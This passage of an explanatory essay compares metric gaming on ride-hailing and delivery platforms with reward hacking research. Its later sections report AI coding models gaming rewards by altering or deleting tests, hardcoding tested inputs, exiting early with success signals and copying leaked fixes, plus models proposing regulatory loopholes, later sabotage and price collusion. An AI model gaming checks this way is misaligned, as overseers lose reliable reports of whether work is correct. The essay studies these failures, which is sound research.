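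The case ended without a ruling on this. The companies settled in June 2024, days after both sides submitted their proposed findings. Fortune (2024) reports that they agreed to pay $175 million and to guarantee drivers minimum pay.

### A conflict of interest or a specification failure

In its transparency report, Uber says its goal is to keep trips attractive to drivers and affordable for customers, and that its pricing technology aims to optimise match rates. Suppose the algorithm's objective is the number of matches. A driver accepts an offer if it beats waiting for the next one. When more drivers log in and waits grow longer, a driver who used to hold out for $20 an hour may settle for $16. The algorithm could then cut pay and still meet its target, because an accepted offer would no longer be a good sign of decent pay. That would be a specification failure, and Uber could fix it by adding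 drivers' earnings per hour, counting time spent waiting, to the objective.

Now suppose Uber told the algorithm to maximise the company's revenue after paying drivers, as long as enough drivers accept trips. The same pay cut would then be what Uber asked for. Drivers and riders could still object that Uber has a conflict of interest, because it sets both the fare and the pay and keeps the difference. Uber would have no reason to adopt a metric that served them better, so they would need competition, collective bargaining or a law such as New York's minimum-pay rule.

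The public evidence fits both explanations. Uber's profit from ride-hailing rose from $2.1 billion in 2019 to $7.9 billion in 2025, according to Consumer Reports, but a growing business could increase its profit that much under either objective. Uber's internal records would be more informative.

| Internal record | Evidence of a conflict of interest | Evidence of a specification failure |
|---|---|---|
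| The algorithm's objective | Revenue kept by Uber | Matches, or a poor measure of drivers' earnings |
| Tests before launch | Managers saw hourly pay fall and launched anyway | Managers checked acceptance but not hourly pay |
| Reviews after launch | Managers kept the rule because revenue rose | Managers treated lower pay as a fault and tried to fix it |

The objective may well combine matches and revenue, in which case the weight on each would matter most. Test results could also mislead managers acting in good faith. If they compared drivers within one city, they could have missed longer waits that affected all of those drivers.

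For now, the conflict of interest is much easier to establish than a specification failure. Uber sets both the rider's fare and the driver's pay and keeps the difference, whatever its algorithm maximises. To show a specification failure, a critic would also have to show that Uber meant the algorithm to protect drivers' earnings or keep fares fair, and the company's public statements are too vague to prove that. "Attractive", for example, could mean good pay or just enough for someone to accept.

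Neither Uber nor Lyft allows independent audits. Uber calls the relevant data "sensitive intellectual property" and Lyft calls it proprietary. In one document, Senator Lee's office asks whether the companies have separated fares from pay, and notes that a House committee has written to both about using consumer data to tailor prices. Answers about data alone wouldn't settle the dispute, because an algorithm can maximise the company's share without using personal information.

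## How the cases compare with reward hacking in simulations and trained AI models

People outside Uber can't tell whether its pricing algorithm has failed, because they don't know what Uber built it to do. Researchers who study reward hacking in simulations avoid this problem by writing down the goal themselves and training the program only on a proxy. They can then measure when the proxy and the goal diverge, and prove theorems about it.

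### How rarely a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable if some change of behaviour raises it while lowering the true objective. If J₁ is the average score on the true objective and J₂ the average score on the proxy, the proxy is hackable when there are two ways of behaving, π and π′, for which

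J₂(π′) > J₂(π) and J₁(π′) < J₁(π)

One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to its owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, a higher-scoring plan is never worse for the owner than a lower-scoring one. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning it alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

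The proxy that covers two rooms is safe because the robot has only a short list of fixed plans. A proxy is much harder to make safe when plans can be mixed, for example if a platform can alternate between three dispatch rules.

| Dispatch rule | True objective | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A on half the days, C on the others | 5 | 5 |

The proxy ranks A, B and C correctly, so it is safe to use if the platform must pick one of the three and keep it. But switching from B to the mixture raises the proxy from 3 to 5 and lowers the true objective from 6 to 5.

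Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is safe only if it ranks every possible behaviour exactly as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the objective gives every behaviour the same score. Considering only behaviour that scores close to the maximum doesn't change this result.

By this standard, nearly every metric in the marketplace cases is hackable. New York's utilization rate rises when a company locks drivers out, and Bike Angels earn points by emptying a station and refilling it. Lyft's 2021 matching objective is almost certainly hackable too, but there is no evidence that it did any harm.

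Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy may never be hacked. The definition also covers behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but does a lot of good. For example, a robot could neglect the dishes and solve climate change, though it is very unlikely to discover how to do this while learning to wash dishes.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes counting something as reward hacking only if the true objective falls below a threshold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a version in which a proxy that normally tracks the goal is hackable if maximising it serves the goal less well than some reference behaviour would. For Bike Angels, the natural reference is a city without the scheme. If every member did whatever earned the most points, Lyft might well be better off without it.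 But fewer than ten of the tens of thousands of members were flippers, so the scheme was probably still well worth having.

These definitions also assume that there is a true objective, but they don't determine whose goal it should be. Bike Angels comes close to having one, since almost everyone involved wants bikes and docks where riders need them. In New York, however, the Taxi and Limousine Commission wanted drivers to earn a decent income, while Uber and Lyft wanted to limit what they paid. A lockout counts as hacking the utilization rate if the Commission's goal is the true objective, but it serves the companies' goal.

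### Predictions that change what they predict

Meituan's delivery deadlines raise a different problem, because riders responded to each deadline and so changed the data used to set the next one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, when a bank predicts that a borrower has a high risk of defaulting, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

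A prediction is stable if it is the best one for the data it produces, so that retraining on those data changes nothing. It is optimal if no other prediction would have a lower loss, the measure of how bad its errors are, when each is judged on the data it would itself produce. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently well-behaved losses, retraining settles on a single stable prediction if

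ε < γ / β

Here ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the prediction. β is how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the data, and γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. When the prediction is a single number and the loss is the squared error, β equals γ, so the condition is that the data move less than the prediction does.

Suppose Meituan uses its predicted delivery time as the deadline, and riders take 6 minutes plus 80 percent of whatever deadline they get. A 45-minute deadline leads to 42-minute deliveries. If 42 minutes becomes the next deadline, deliveries take 39.6 minutes, and the deadline eventually settles at 30 minutes. Riders then take exactly 30 minutes, so the prediction is stable and also optimal, because its error is zero. But if the trip takes 40 minutes at legal speeds, riders have to break the law to meet the deadline.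 The loss measures only minutes of error, so it can be zero even when deliveries are unsafe.

If people respond too abruptly to forecasts, retraining may never produce a stable model. One of the paper's examples could describe an app that forecasts driver shortages. Suppose enough drivers come to prevent a shortage whenever the app puts its chance at 50 percent or more, but too few come when the forecast is lower. An app retrained on the latest outcome will alternate between forecasting 0 and 100 percent, and will be wrong every time.

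Retraining can also settle on the worst choice available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves this with an algebraic example that could describe a platform deciding how many cars to keep in a suburb. Suppose residents use the app more when they can count on a car, so each car earns 80 cents an hour for every car stationed there, and ten cars earn $8 an hour each. Each extra driver costs more to attract than the last, and θ cars cost θ²/2 dollars an hour. With ten cars, the most the suburb has room for, the platform takes in $80 an hour, pays $50 and keeps $30.

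The platform sees from last month's data that each car earned $8 an hour, and assumes this won't change with the number of cars. The ninth and tenth cars each cost more than $8 an hour, so it cuts the number to eight. But with eight cars, each earns only $6.40 an hour, so the same calculation the next month would lead it to cut more.

| Average number of cars | Hourly earnings per car | Hourly profit | Number recommended next |
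|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $8.00 | $30.00 | 8 |
| 8 | $6.40 | $19.20 | 6.4 |
| 6.4 | $5.12 | $12.29 | 5.12 |
| 0 | $0 | $0 | 0 |

The condition for settling holds because ε is 0.8 and γ/β is 1. The platform settles at no cars and no profit, although it could have kept ten cars and made $30 an hour.

Miller and colleagues compare a stable prediction to an echo chamber, because it is reliable only on the data that results from using it. They suggest estimating how people respond to different predictions, then choosing one with that response in mind. A ride-hailing company could estimate the response by sending different numbers of cars to similar suburbs. This may not be worth the effort where people respond only slightly, because Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal predictions are close together in that case, under suitable conditions.

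### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort failures by what breaks the link between a metric and its goal. They use "regulator" to mean whoever relies on the metric, which in a marketplace is often the company.

| Variant | What breaks the link | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks the largest errors | Algorithms that win tests by taking drivers from the comparison group |
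| Extremal | The metric reaches a range where the old link no longer holds | Matching every request when few drivers are idle |
| Causal | The regulator's own action changes the link | Delivery deadlines that made riders hurry |
| Adversarial | Somebody with a different goal exploits the metric | Bike Angels who emptied stations in order to refill them |

Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional failure unavoidable with any inexact metric. Extremal failure is easier to miss because the metric may have worked well for years. Matching more requests increases completed trips while a city has plenty of idle drivers, but reduces them in a wild goose chase.

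One example of causal failure is a regulator who builds so many windmills that they change the wind speeds used to plan them. Similarly, Meituan's delivery times came to reflect the pressure of its deadlines as well as the length of the journey.

The adversarial variant covers the most marketplace cases. It includes the cobra effect, named after a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Station flipping is nearly the same scheme with bicycles. Amazon used distance from a shop to choose between couriers but didn't pay them for being close, and some couriers hung phones in trees so that it would choose them. This is closer to what the paper calls Campbell's law, in which people exploit a regulator's choice of metric even though the regulator offers them no incentive.

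A case can also fit more than one variant. The New York lockouts were adversarial, but the companies changed the metric directly, like a teacher who raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this method under causal failure.

Star ratings are harder to classify. Customers who gave five stars for a mediocre job had a different goal from the platform, but it was usually to spare the worker. The case is partly causal, because the platform's use of the scores gave customers a reason to be generous. Ratings also rose over nine years, and none of the four variants describes how the link between a metric and its goal weakens gradually.

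Uber's practice of setting fares and driver pay separately may not be comparable to reward hacking at all. Manheim and Garrabrant define failure by the goal of whoever uses the metric. If Uber wants revenue and its algorithm raises revenue, Goodhart's law doesn't apply, however little drivers earn. Similarly, the DoorDash couriers who declined low offers made the system fail only if it is judged by DoorDash's goal.

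### What language models do with a flawed reward

Developers train many coding models by reinforcement learning on real software bugs. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains the usual method. The model receives a description of a bug and the program as it was before someone fixed it, and earns a reward if its version passes hidden tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for a correct repair. Known exploits include altering or deleting the tests, writing code that works only for the tested inputs, and ending the program early with a success signal.

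Models can also look up the answer. Software projects keep a history of every change, so a carelessly prepared copy of a project may still contain the fix a model is asked to write. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that its agents obtained published fixes and used them to build their own answers.

Such leaks are hard to find in advance. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 sets of environments during training, despite an audit before training began. Some environments leaked answers and others contained broken tasks. One named the hidden tests in its feedback to the model.

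Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested a setting closer to the marketplace cases. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations with loopholes that later amendments had closed. They removed those amendments, asked a language model for strategies that would score well, without asking for loopholes, and trained it on the results. When a strategy exploited a loophole, they added a written patch forbidding it, and any later strategy that violated a patch received no reward.

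In a simulation of airline ticketing, the model earned one point for each dollar a traveller saved and 50 for a successful arrival. It suggested buying a cheaper ticket to a place beyond the traveller's destination, carrying only hand luggage and getting off at the connection. It also advised against linking a frequent-flyer account to such bookings, since the airline could suspend the account or confiscate the miles.

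The trained model rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed, but the untrained model found 54 percent when sampled equally often. The loopholes were publicly documented, so many of them may have been in the model's pretraining data. In the 40 invented rule systems, training did no better than the best of the simpler search methods. The study is good evidence that models propose loopholes when rewarded for a score, but weaker evidence that training teaches them to find new ones.

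### Finding, replaying and repairing an exploit

A model in training can find an exploit by trial and error without identifying it as one. When Liu and colleagues asked their trained model to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes it had found. But Citi Bike's station flippers knew they were exploiting the system. People can also share an exploit, so only one driver or courier has to discover it. The wild goose chase arises from ordinary requests and matches rather than from an exploit that someone discovered.

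*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models gamed a set of simple simulated safety tests without any training on them, much as a driver might game a platform after reading its rules. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites an evaluation by METR, a group that tests AI models, which found reward hacking in OpenAI's o3.

Researchers can replay an exploit in a simulation, change one rule and run it again. Developers can also search records of everything a model tried, as the Avalon-M1 team did throughout training. By contrast, nobody can rerun 2024 in New York without the lockouts. Outsiders can't easily rerun the training of large companies' biggest models either, so they depend on the developer's account of it, much as they depend on Uber's account of its pricing.

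Correcting the reward can end an exploit if it removes the gain. In simulations, Liu and colleagues multiplied the scoring penalties by up to 20, which delayed the discovery of the first loophole but barely reduced the number eventually found. When they then continued training for 100 rounds in five rule systems, the model kept finding loopholes, and some of its later strategies complied with the wording of the patches but used the same underlying trick. Lyft's ban on station flipping is a patch of this kind because it forbids a profitable loop without changing the formula that makes it profitable.

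New York removed the gain from lockouts by fixing the utilization rate, but the new rule came 15 months after the 2024 lockouts began. Developers can test a corrected reward before anyone depends on the model, and if it fails they can discard the model and start again, which a city can't do with its drivers.

Correcting the reward may come too late for a model that has already learned to exploit it. The Avalon-M1 team cites 2025 research in which models that learned reward hacks in coding environments later misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. It was still fixing and removing training environments that encouraged bad behaviour.

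### Whether secrecy protects a rule

Uber kept its surge formula secret, but drivers at Reagan National could exploit it once they noticed that fares rose when they logged off. Secrecy may slow this down, but it also favors people who work out the rule first, like the couriers who put phones in trees.

Article 9 of the Platform Work Directive will require platforms in the European Union to reveal more. They will have to tell workers the main parameters of their automated decisions, the relative importance of each, and how a worker's own behaviour affects the result. The directive covers pay and task pricing. According to Wang and Fielbaum, it requires platforms to disclose the parameters and the logic but not the formulas. Drivers' rights under the directive will depend on when and how each country writes it into national law, which is due by December 2026.

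Wang and Fielbaum's Manhattan simulation, published in October 2026, tested what might happen when drivers run by language models can read such rules. The platform paid idle drivers to relocate. Under its reactive policy, it sent them to areas where it had just lost requests. Under its anticipatory policy, it used a forecast and paid for a move only if the expected extra commission exceeded the cost.

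Half of the tests gave drivers a plain-language description of the rules, with no formulas or numbers. These drivers declined about 25 percent of relocation offers under both policies, instead of 80 percent, but the effect on the platform's daily finances depended on the policy.

| Change after disclosure | Reactive policy | Anticipatory policy |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to relocating drivers | +$3,430 | +$620 |
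| Commission from fares | −$1,990 | +$950 |
| Platform profit | −$5,420 (−3.7%) | +$330 (+0.2%) |

The reactive policy lost money because it was wasteful, not because drivers gamed it. Hiding the rules had concealed the waste, since drivers turned down most of the paid offers, though many then drove to the same places unpaid. Once they understood the offers, they accepted them, and the platform began paying for moves it had been getting free. Many of those moves did little good. The policy kept sending drivers to areas that had lost requests during the evening peak, and by the time they arrived there were few new ones. Drivers' average income also fell by $2.80 a day.

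The models were not meant to imitate people, and human drivers may misread the rules, distrust them or have reasons other than money to stay where they are. The Manhattan test used only one language model and one day of taxi records, from March 2016. The number of passenger requests didn't change with fares or waiting times. Wang and Fielbaum compared two models in a smaller simulation with ten drivers. Disclosure under the reactive policy lowered the platform's profit with one model and raised it with the other.

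The simulated drivers also couldn't log off, so they couldn't create a false shortage like the one at Reagan National. They had no memory between decisions, which made it hard for them to learn to cooperate. Wang and Fielbaum cite an experiment in which language models that kept notes while setting prices came to charge more than competitive prices, so real drivers' AI assistants might learn to coordinate in ways the simulated drivers could not.
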